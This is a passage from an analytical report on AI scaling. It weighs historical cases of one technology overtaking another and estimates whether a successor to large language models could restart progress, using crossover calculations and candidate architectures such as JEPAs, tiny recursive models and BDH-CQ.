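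Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the idea on disk drives in 1992. He found that the same component could stop improving at one company while another company got far more out of it. A technology could therefore stop improving because managers expected it to and moved their engineers elsewhere. OpenAI's flat stretch in pretraining loss may be a case of this. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he described successors that took the market while the older technology was still improving. Small disk drives held less data than large ones, but makers of small computers bought them anyway, and the small drives improved until they were good enough for the large drives' customers.

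### Evidence from 25 technologies

The best data come from *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), a study by marketing researchers that followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and data storage, some for more than a century. The performance of most technologies stayed the same for years, jumped, and then stayed the same again, rather than following a smooth S-curve.

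To test this, the researchers hid the last five years of each record and tried to predict them. Their own model, which predicts the size of each jump and the wait before it, had a median error of 0.20. Assuming that nothing would change gave an error of 0.24, which was better than the 0.27 from the logistic curve, a standard S-curve. Someone looking at a flat stretch therefore can't easily tell whether the technology has reached its limit or is between jumps.

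A technology that has been overtaken can also regain the lead. LCD screens first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before LCDs passed them for good in 2001. In a summary of their research, Sood and Tellis describe a longer reversal in lighting, where gas-discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it after almost 20 years with a large improvement. LLMs could likewise regain the lead if they stalled and another approach passed them.

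The data also allow a rough check of Alexander's prediction that a successor would improve at the same rate. These are the long-run growth rates that Sood and colleagues estimated, converted to percentages:

| Market | Older technology | Growth per year | Newer technology | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Incandescent bulb | about 1% | LED | about 9% |
| Monitors | Cathode-ray tube | about 10% | LCD | about 16% |
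| Data storage | Magnetic | about 32% | Optical | about 13% |

Newer technologies improved faster on average, but the rate could rise ninefold or fall by more than half. These rates measure improvement over time rather than per unit of effort, so they also reflect how much money was spent on each technology. Technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and with longer waits between them, possibly because researchers and funding were split among them. This is a small reason to doubt that laboratories would recover quickly by trying many replacements for LLMs at once.

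### From n-grams to neural language models

Before neural networks, most language models were n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting how often each word has followed the previous few. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^14 sequences of three words and 3 × 10^23 of five, so most sensible sequences never appear in even a huge collection of text. An n-gram model also learns nothing about "the cat slept" from having seen "the dog slept". A neural network represents similar words by similar numbers, so it can apply what it learns about one to the other.

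N-gram models had not stalled. In 2007, Brants and colleagues at Google trained them on up to 2 trillion words, and translation quality was still improving at the largest size they tried. Neural models later overtook them. On a standard test with about a billion words of training text, a good five-word n-gram model gave the correct next word a typical probability of 1.5%, while the best single neural network that Jozefowicz and colleagues built in 2016 gave it 3.3%. Bengio and colleagues had published the basic neural design more than a decade earlier, but it needed far more computation than counting word sequences and for years was too slow to train on so much text.

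Neural models probably also had a steeper slope, since n-gram models need many more examples for each word of added context, but the historical record can't confirm this. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted about 90 formulas to the results of 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023. Formulas in which the slope differed between architectures or changed over time fitted about as well as one in which better methods only made compute go further. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. There is better evidence that the slope changed with the later move from LSTMs to transformers, but LSTMs were also still improving at the time.

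### Speech recognition

Speech recognition came closer to a real stall. The standard systems combined hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, with Gaussian mixtures, which score how well each short slice of sound fits each state. By 2010, error rates on recorded telephone conversations had improved little for about a decade.

Around 2011, researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks and kept most of the rest of the system. A 2012 joint review by four research groups, with Geoffrey Hinton as lead author, reported that on one test of telephone speech, with 309 hours of training data, the old system got 27.4% of words wrong and the new one 18.5%.

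But the old system could still improve with more data. A version that was trained on about 2,000 hours and also adapted to each speaker got 18.6% wrong. So the neural network needed at most a sixth as much data. This one comparison can't show whether the network's error fell faster with more data or was only lower by a constant factor. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 later showed that neural systems could keep improving, with errors falling by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data.

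The successor had also been available for a long time. Researchers had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models since about 1990, without displacing Gaussian mixtures. The networks became much better when graphics processors made it practical to train deep ones on hundreds of hours of speech. It therefore took about twenty years for hardware to make this approach work, far longer than the few months Alexander allows for. Today's laboratories have far more compute, which should shorten such a delay unless the successor needs something else they lack.

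### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as an LLM processes words, whereas a convolutional network builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, compared the two after training on 300 million labelled images. The transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute to perform equally well, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off. They had done worse than convolutional networks on smaller datasets, so the new design seemed to overtake the old one once it had enough data.

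Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks couldn't compete at large scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised a convolutional network, partly by copying design choices from transformers, and found that it matched or beat a transformer of similar size, even with more training data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with the largest compute budget 275 times the smallest. Loss followed a power law in compute, and the best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the published results of vision transformers with similar budgets.

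So convolutional networks hadn't stalled, and much of vision transformers' apparent advantage came from comparing them with outdated convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues relied on other groups' results for the transformers, so either method could still be slightly better. Vision transformers still spread widely, partly because they fit easily into systems that also handle text. Another approach could likewise replace LLMs without scaling any better than they do.

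### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, most closely match Alexander's account. The older type, called a deep learning recommendation model (DLRM), takes a list of facts about a user and an item and predicts whether the user will click. It stores most of its parameters in enormous lookup tables, with an entry for each user or item.

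*Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022) reports that Facebook's recommendation models grew 20-fold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, while their training data grew only 2.4-fold. The study tested several ways of enlarging such models and concluded that "parameter scaling is out of steam for the model architecture under study", as quoted in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025). More data still helped, so parameters were the only input that had stopped improving results.

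In 2024 a team at Meta introduced HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units), which treats a user's past actions as a sequence and predicts the next one, much as an LLM predicts the next token. The team reported that quality followed a power law across three orders of magnitude of training compute. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says that HSTU kept improving up to 1.5 trillion parameters, while older models stagnated at around 200 billion. *FuXi-α* (2025) also cites the finding that older models gain less from extra compute. If these reports are right, changing the network and the training task made HSTU improve faster with added compute than the older models did, even though it learned from the same kind of user records.

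The delay was also short, with about eighteen months between the verdict on the older models and HSTU, although researchers had used transformers on sequences of user actions since 2018. But this was an easy kind of restart, because the engineers could borrow a method that had already scaled in another field. If LLMs stalled, engineers working on other kinds of AI would have no larger success in a neighboring field to copy.

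Some researchers don't accept that the restart happened. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) says that nobody has yet established a predictable scaling law for recommendation like those for LLMs. It attributes this to flaws in raw user records and predicts that even the best architecture will scale unpredictably on them. But *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) says that HSTU was the first transformer-like recommender to scale favourably, and claims that its successor, ULTRA-HSTU, improves even faster with added compute. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement because the largest results depend on private data.

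### Reasoning training

Among LLMs, the closest example of a successor restarting a stalled curve is the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, solved about 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o, although the two models had about the same pretraining loss.

Reasoning training restored progress while the pretraining curve was flat, which is the pattern Alexander predicts. But pretraining had only paused, as its later gains showed, and reasoning training needs a pretrained model to start from. It let developers also scale the compute a model uses to practice on problems and the compute it uses to think before each answer.

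Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how practice scales. They found that the share of mathematics problems a model solves follows an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. One run used the paper's preferred recipe, ScaleRL, to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

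In one comparison, ScaleRL's B was about 2. With that value, the formula gives:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times | 80% |
| 4 times | 94% |
| 10 times | 99% |

Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), the same form as the pretraining loss formula but with a different exponent. With pretraining's slope of 1/6, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so pretraining approaches its floor very slowly. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems can achieve nearly all of its possible improvement within a tenfold increase in compute.

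The ceiling can move, however. For ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.61, give or take about 0.02. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model think for longer slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues also trained repeatedly on one collection of problems and measured success on problems from the same collection. A harder or more varied collection would have its own ceiling. Reasoning training may itself be a series of S-curves, which developers extend with better recipes, new problems and larger base models.

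The early speed of progress is also hard to repeat. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Starting from 3.75%, a 27-fold increase would match pretraining compute. After that, developers could scale reinforcement learning only about as fast as their total compute grew. A successor that starts small can catch up quickly in the same way, which would make its first years a poor guide to its later pace.

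How much further reasoning training can go depends partly on the older pretraining curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them to solve chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. As total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for one small model, but pretraining never became unnecessary.

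Shen and colleagues warn that the flat top of the S-curve appears only after very long training, so shorter runs can't locate it reliably. Over the range they tested, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis described the gains well enough. A developer with a few good years of data could easily mistake the steep middle of an S-curve for a lasting trend.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training on mathematics. The trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original models often solved more, especially in mathematics. But on one planning task, training raised both first-attempt success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share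 of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted one model's solutions by strategy. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the model before training, though more attempts might have produced some of them. Gains outside mathematics varied, and when two models were trained on the same problems, one often improved on other tasks while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. This would explain how ability could rise so far without a better base model, and why the base model would eventually limit it.

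### Protein language models

Protein language models show that a successful method can fail to bring benefits in a new field. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Meta's ESM-2 models apply the LLM method to these strings. They are transformers with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, trained to fill in hidden letters. Larger versions do this better, and their internal representations contain more information about the protein's three-dimensional shape.

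Biologists also want to predict how a mutation will affect what a protein does. ProteinGym, a large set of laboratory measurements, provides a test of these predictions. For ESM-2, the correlation between predicted and measured effects rises with model size up to the 650-million-parameter version, which scores about 0.41. The 15-billion-parameter version, 23 times larger, scores about 0.40. Better prediction of natural sequences had stopped improving the model's predictions of mutation effects, perhaps because a protein's sequence depends on its ancestry as well as on how well the protein works.

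Other kinds of information have helped protein shape prediction more than size has. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters, but it receives the sequences of related proteins, lined up to show which positions change together. It predicts protein shapes more accurately than ESMFold, which relies on the larger ESM-2. A successor to LLMs could also gain little from added size if its training task were only loosely related to the abilities people wanted from it.

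### Failed successors

The AI cases in which a new method took over, or seemed to, differ in how far the old one had stalled:

| New method | State of the old method | What the new method offered |
|---|---|---|
| Neural language models | Still improving with more text | Probably a better slope |
| Deep learning in speech | Little progress for a decade, but more data still helped | At least a better coefficient |
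| Vision transformers | Still improving | A better coefficient at first, which better convolutional networks then matched |
| Sequence models in recommendation | Larger models had stopped helping, but more data still did | A better slope, according to Meta |
| Reasoning training | Pretraining paused and later resumed | New inputs, with a ceiling that depends on the base model |

None of these old methods had clearly reached the point where no additional input would improve it. This weakens the historical case that a successor can restart progress after a complete stall, because that case has hardly been tested. It also suggests that Alexander is wrong to expect laboratories to leave new paradigms alone until LLMs hit a wall. Successors have usually arrived while the old method still worked, so LLMs might be replaced before they visibly stall.

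The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the successors that won. Hinton and colleagues proposed capsule networks in 2017 to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks. The capsule networks did well on small images but never replaced convolutional networks. In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications to the transformer and found that most made no meaningful difference. Even the data from Sood and colleagues cover only technologies that reached the market, so they leave out rivals that failed in the laboratory.

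Alexander can reply that he needs only one proposal to succeed. If laboratories had 20 independent proposals, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 18%. We can't tell from past winners alone which of these is closer to the truth. The proposals also aren't really independent, since many would need the same chips and could fail for the same reason.

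A fairer sample would start with stalls, whatever happened next. Some were never reversed. Airliners cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s, and Concorde, which flew more than twice as fast, retired in 2003 without a successor. Other stalls were followed by growth in a different measure. The clock speed of desktop processors rose roughly a hundredfold between 1990 and 2005 and has less than doubled since. Chipmakers turned to processors that do many calculations at once, which restarted growth in total computing power and made modern AI possible, but did much less for programs that have to work one step at a time. A successor to LLMs could likewise progress rapidly on physical tasks, for example, while barely improving the abilities that had stalled.

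## What a successor needs in order to restart growth

A successor to LLMs could improve with more compute and still not restart growth, which requires returning to at least the earlier pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the capabilities index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A successor that gained 6 points a year would be scaling, but at less than half the recent rate.

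To restart growth, a successor has to overtake LLMs at a scale somebody can afford and then keep improving. Whether it can depends on what it learns from, how well it runs on existing chips, whether developers can tell from small experiments that it is promising, and whether its products earn enough to pay for larger experiments.

### A crossover within reach

Suppose developers train an LLM and a successor on the same data with 10^20 FLOP each, which is a small experiment by current standards. The two have the same floor, but the successor's reducible loss is 20% higher, so it would need about three times as much compute to match the LLM. If the successor's slope γ₂ is steeper than the LLM's slope γ₁, the gap narrows as compute C grows:

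successor's reducible loss / LLM's reducible loss = 1.2 × (C/10^20)^−(γ₂ − γ₁)

The curves cross where this ratio equals 1:

C = 10^20 × 1.2^(1/(γ₂ − γ₁))

With slopes of 0.15 and 0.18, the power is 1/0.03, or about 33, and the crossover comes at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. With slopes of 0.15 and 0.16, the power is 100 and the crossover comes at about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost 200,000 times as much compute.

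If a chip like Nvidia's H200 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and rents for $3 an hour, a training run at the nearer crossover costs about $90,000 and one at the further crossover about $17 billion. Epoch AI describes even 10^23 FLOP as well below the frontier, so a university group might manage the first run. The second would use about 17 times as much compute as the largest training run with a public estimate, which Epoch AI lists as Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

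The starting handicap matters as much as the slope. This table gives the crossover for an LLM slope of 0.15:

| Successor's extra loss at 10^20 FLOP | Successor's slope 0.16 | Slope 0.17 | Slope 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 20% | 8 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 50% | 4 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^25 |

Transformers that grow during training have a scaling curve whose slope is only about 0.005 steeper than that of ordinary transformers. This small difference is useful because they start out ahead. If they started 20% behind, they would never catch up in practice.

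Slope measurements are hardly precise enough for this calculation. Porian and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found slopes from 0.092 to 0.106 for ordinary transformers in a single study. That spread of 0.014 is larger than the 0.01 difference between the two slopes in the second example. The calculation also assumes a shared floor. If the successor's floor is higher, a steeper slope may never be enough. The calculation doesn't apply to a successor that learns from video or experience.

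All of this assumes that LLMs keep improving. If they instead stopped at 10^26 FLOP, for a reason that didn't affect the successor, the successor with a slope of 0.16 and a 20% handicap would match them at about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, because LLM performance would no longer be rising. Even a successor with no slope advantage would match them at 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about nine months of compute growth beyond 10^26 at the recent rate of five times a year. A distant crossover is therefore a good reason for developers to stay with LLMs while LLMs improve, but a much smaller obstacle after they stall. This supports Alexander's view that a replacement could catch up quickly, provided that the same problem doesn't stop it too.

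### More than a one-off gain

If the successor does share the limit that stopped LLMs, a lower coefficient gives it one improvement before it stalls too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. A successor that needs a third of the compute for the same result is therefore worth:

log 3 / log 5 = 0.68 years

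That is about eight months of ordinary growth, or seven to ten months across Epoch AI's range. The equivalent time rises more slowly than the size of the gain. A tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth, and a thousandfold gain equals a little over four years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models had the same effect as about ten times as much pretraining compute, so even that change was equivalent to less than a year and a half of growth.

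A one-time thousandfold gain wouldn't restart growth, because progress would stall again after the jump. It would still be very important, since four years of progress at once could make AI systems far more capable, and what happened afterwards might matter less.

One-off gains can also make up for a slowdown in compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Epoch AI explains elsewhere that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total because their revenue and funding grew so quickly. Once they use a large share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on total production.

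If training compute then grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, better methods would have to double efficiency every year on top of the progress they already make. A single threefold gain would cover the difference for about 19 months. To sustain growth after that, developers would need a steady supply of such gains, a steeper scaling slope, or an input that LLMs couldn't use.

### A training signal that grows with compute

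Under the Chinchilla rule, training data should grow about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. If robot policies followed the same rule, Generalist AI would have to expand its 270,000 hours of recordings to about 15 million in five years and record many of them in new places.

Agents that learn from experience have an advantage here, especially in self-play, where the opponent improves along with the agent, so the games stay difficult.

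Tiny recursive models show how little a larger network can help when the data doesn't grow. These networks solve puzzles by revising an answer many times. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced a version with two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps track of the question x, its current answer y, and a list of numbers z that it uses as a scratchpad. In each round it updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer:

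z ← f(x, y, z), repeated six times
y ← f(y, z)

The same small network f does both jobs. Three rounds make up one step, and the model takes up to 16 steps per puzzle. During training, the model's answer is compared with the correct one after each step, so the model learns to improve whatever answer it has reached.

A variant with 5 million parameters and no attention layers solved 87.4% of 423,000 very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 others and shuffled copies of them. The 7-million-parameter version, which uses attention, solved 74.7%. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples, then applies it to a new grid. The version with attention scored 44.6% on this test, compared with 29.6% for the one without. DeepSeek R1, an LLM with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8%, but a version of Grok 4 scored 66.7%.

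But the Sudoku variant got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged it. With four layers instead of two, and fewer repetitions to keep the total work about the same, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Replacing parts of the network with a mixture of experts also hurt. More repetition helped only up to a point:

| Layers of computation per step | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 | 63.2% |
| 20 | 81.9% |
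| 42 | 87.4% |
| 72 | 84.2% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the failure of larger networks to overfitting, probably from too little data, and says that researchers still need to find scaling laws for these models. The shortage was partly deliberate, since the experiment was meant to test learning from few examples and a program can generate as many Sudokus as needed. The results show that a method can be very efficient with 1,000 examples and still not benefit from a larger network, but they don't rule out that tiny recursive models would scale with plentiful data.

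### A fit to existing chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication, which neural networks largely consist of. Those processors worked through instructions mostly in sequence and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory.

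Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Chipmakers have since designed AI chips specifically for matrix multiplication, which makes it harder for an unusual design to compete. Capsule networks may have suffered from this. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, which found that the networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. She doesn't claim that capsule networks would otherwise have won, and nobody can tell from their failure whether the idea or the hardware caused it.

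A successor could have its own chip. Hooker estimated that developing one takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. The cost is probably higher now, but it is tiny compared with the industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. The delay is a bigger problem, because it is far longer than the few months of confusion that Alexander expects. Chips based on new materials would have lead times of 10 to 20 years.

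FLOP counts don't show how well a design suits the chips it runs on. If a new design needs a third of the FLOP but keeps the chips only a third as busy, training takes just as long and costs just as much. LSTMs fitted the chips badly because, unlike transformers, they can't train on every token of a passage at once. Conversely, a better fit can save time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a way of organising a transformer's calculations.

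Developers can't make up for slow training by letting it run longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, a successor that used chips inefficiently would need more of them.

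Most candidates should run well enough on current chips, since JEPAs, video generators and the networks inside learning agents all rely mainly on matrix multiplication. Tiny recursive models are a little harder to run. A two-layer network that takes all 16 steps performs 672 layers of computation in sequence, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of scratchpad updates, training ran out of memory. For agents that act in the real world, the speed of events is a tighter limit than the chips.

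### Evidence readable at small scale

A successor has to show promise in small training runs, because companies test a method at that scale before spending billions on a larger run. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in the publication Transformer, says a developer wants to be sure that the algorithm is right before making the large investment.

A steep slope can be hard to see at that stage. Take the two successors from the crossover example, which both have 20% more reducible loss than an LLM at 10^20 FLOP:

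| Training compute (FLOP) | Extra loss, slope 0.18 | Extra loss, slope 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 38% | 26% |
| 10^20 | 20% | 20% |
| 10^22 | 5% | 15% |

A laboratory that tested both methods only at 10^18 FLOP would choose the wrong one. Testing each at several sizes would show the steeper one catching up, provided the laboratory tuned both well at every size. A large company can afford these tests, but deciding to run them is harder when a method starts 38% behind, especially if dozens of other proposals look better.

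Small tests can also mislead in the other direction, because many early gains shrink or disappear. LeVJEPA's compute savings shrank as the models grew, and improvements to transformers helped less together than their separate gains implied. Some gains appear only because the older method was poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long considered Adam, the usual training algorithm for transformers, inherently better than the simpler SGD, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. Gundlach's team also found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with SGD in large batches, which shows how much such comparisons can depend on tuning.

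*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Pathway, describes a model with 150 million parameters that solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. The model reads a task's examples one at a time and updates its memory after each. It then works on the new grid by repeatedly transforming a set of internal numbers, which it translates into an answer only at the end. An LLM usually writes out its reasoning in words, and has to run the whole network again for every token.

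The paper puts BDH-CQ's cost at $0.0007 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% on its low setting and cost about 11 times as much at prices after a large cut in July 2026. The comparison somewhat favors BDH-CQ because Engdahl and colleagues compared their own calculated hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a cost of $0.0027 for a setting with the same score, in which case Luna would cost about three times as much.

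The score appears reliable. Outside researchers reproduced it without access to the model's parameters, although they are also co-authors of the paper. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, replicated it too. The score shows only that this design is cheap to run on one kind of puzzle, on which many other models score far higher, but Kaiser takes it as proof that architecture, as well as scale, can drive the next leap in AI reasoning.

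To restart growth, BDH-CQ would have to improve quickly with more training compute, but Engdahl and colleagues have published no curve showing that it does. They say that early experiments confirm "Transformer-like scaling laws" between 1 billion and 600 billion parameters, but they give no data, and Live Science describes 600 billion parameters as a size that Pathway plans to reach. If the claim is right, it suggests a slope similar to an LLM's, so the new design would at best improve the coefficient.

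The paper does show that the model improves when it thinks for longer before answering. It scored 21% on the lowest setting, 27% on the middle one and 29.5% on the highest, with the cost rising by similar amounts each time. The second increase helped less than half as much as the first, though three scores are too few to fit a trend. All three come from a single trained model, so they don't measure the effect of training.

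Like an LLM, BDH-CQ learns a new task from its examples without changing its parameters. This is an improvement on tiny recursive models, which Engdahl and colleagues explain are trained on examples from the same tasks they will be tested on. Those models need more training for each new task, which brings the cost to $1.76 per task. Other groups are also extending the recursive approach. HRM-Text, a version for language, has a billion parameters, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions GRAM, which turns the method into a generative model. That could help with questions that have several good answers, since the original model can give only one.

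### General ability that pays for the next step

A successor could meet all the earlier conditions and still improve only at a narrow range of tasks. BDH-CQ has trouble combining skills even within its own kind of puzzle. It moved a small pattern to a marked spot in all 72 test cases, and rotated and moved the pattern in all 72, but reflected and moved it correctly in only 47. It sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but got only 1 of 24 cases right with eight bars. Seeing one example with eight bars raised its success on a similar test from 0 to 13 out of 24. So the model had partly learned to sort lists of the lengths it had seen, but had not learned to sort lists in general.

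These tests matter for scaling because they could reveal progress that an overall score hides. If larger versions of BDH-CQ could sort longer lists without longer examples, that would suggest more general ability. Engdahl and colleagues say larger models and longer training will test whether the limits move predictably with scale.

General ability also helps developers pay for scaling. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a run today would spend about $150 billion on one in four years. LLM developers can hope to keep up because one model can write software, answer questions and do office work for millions of customers. A model that only solved puzzles or sorted parcels would have a smaller market, and its developers would probably have to stop scaling sooner.

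Some narrow products earn a great deal of money. Revenue from recommendation systems, for example, has paid for very large models. But growth in such a field can continue for years without bringing general AI any closer.

Investors may also lose patience. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 news report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, says some economists and investors worry that technology companies are spending faster than they can profit from AI. It compares the data-centre boom to those in railways, electrification and the early internet, which all led to downturns before the technology paid off. If LLMs stalled during such a downturn, a successor would have to earn money early, while it was still small and probably worse than the LLMs already on sale.

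### Reusing LLM weights and code

A successor's developers could reuse an LLM's weights (its trained parameters), training data and surrounding software, which would considerably reduce some of the obstacles.

Starting from an LLM might help a successor most by reducing its starting handicap. With a slope of 0.16, reducing the handicap from 20% to 10% lowers the crossover from 8 × 10^27 to about 10^24 FLOP. Agents that begin as LLMs also get their first rewards much sooner, and developers can sell a successor that can already hold a conversation and write code.

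How much a successor can reuse from an LLM depends on how different the two are. Weights work only in a network with a matching structure, so a hybrid that replaces some attention layers can keep most of the LLM's weights, while a JEPA for video can't load any. The JEPA can still learn from LLM-generated text or, like V-JEPA 2, connect to an LLM that handles language.

The head start may also fade. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had learned from English text before learning to write computer code. When code was scarce, the earlier training helped as much as a lot of extra code would have, but its relative value shrank as the amount of code grew. A successor with a vast new source of data might therefore gain little from LLM weights in the end, though the weights could still help it through the expensive early stages.

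Small experiments are harder to interpret when a successor starts from an LLM, because it will score well immediately and most of that score will come from the LLM. To measure what the new method contributes, developers would have to give the original LLM the same amount of extra training and compare how fast the two improve.

A successor to LLMs could reuse their software more easily than their weights. Hooker describes how LISP and Prolog once gave symbolic AI an advantage because they handled logical rules well, while researchers building neural networks mostly had to write low-level code. Today's tools support almost any network made of standard operations, and LLMs can write much of the specialised code that an unusual design needs. A promising design is therefore less likely than in the 1980s to lose out because existing software doesn't suit it.

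Reuse makes it easier for a successor to reach the level of LLMs, but it doesn't make the successor improve faster with scale or give it a training signal that keeps growing. Whether improvement continues beyond that level depends on the new method.

### How the main candidates compare

In the table below, "yes" means that published results support the claim, and "unknown" means that nobody has published the necessary measurement. Agents that learn from experience have the best answer to the data problem, and transformers that grow during training have the best evidence of a steeper slope on text. An agent can use any network, so the two could be combined, but nobody has shown that the combination would keep both strengths. Most candidates lack evidence on the crossover and general ability, which are also the most expensive to test.

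| Candidate | Crossover within reach | More than a one-off gain | Growing training signal | Fits existing chips | Readable at small scale | General and pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers that grow during training | Yes, already ahead at 10^18 FLOP | Slightly; the advantage grows slowly | No, same human text | Yes | Yes, with careful tuning | Probably, as an improvement to LLMs |
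| Diffusion language models | Unlikely, since slopes are similar | No sign of one | No, they need more text than LLMs | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| JEPA world models | Unknown; no shared loss | Unknown | Partly; video is plentiful, varied robot data is not | Yes | Partly; depends on the encoder | Unknown |
| Robot policies | Unknown; no shared loss | Unknown | Partly; people must record new places | Yes | Partly; the largest claims are private | Unknown; physical tasks only so far |
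| Agents learning from experience | Unknown; no shared measure | Yes within some games | Yes, where a program can check results | Yes in simulation; slow in the real world | Often, though some trends dip or reverse | Unknown without an LLM as the starting point |
| BDH-CQ | Unknown | Unknown; only low running cost shown | Unknown | Yes | No published training curve | Unknown; puzzles only so far |
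| Tiny recursive models | Unknown | Unknown | No in the original tests, which used few examples | Mostly; long recursion uses a lot of memory | No; larger versions did worse | No evidence beyond puzzles for the original model |

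## What a change of approach would do to AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts extrapolate from the progress of LLMs. If LLMs stalled, these forecasts would instead depend on how long a successor took to arrive, how quickly it caught up, and how fast it improved after that.

### Resumption, search or jump

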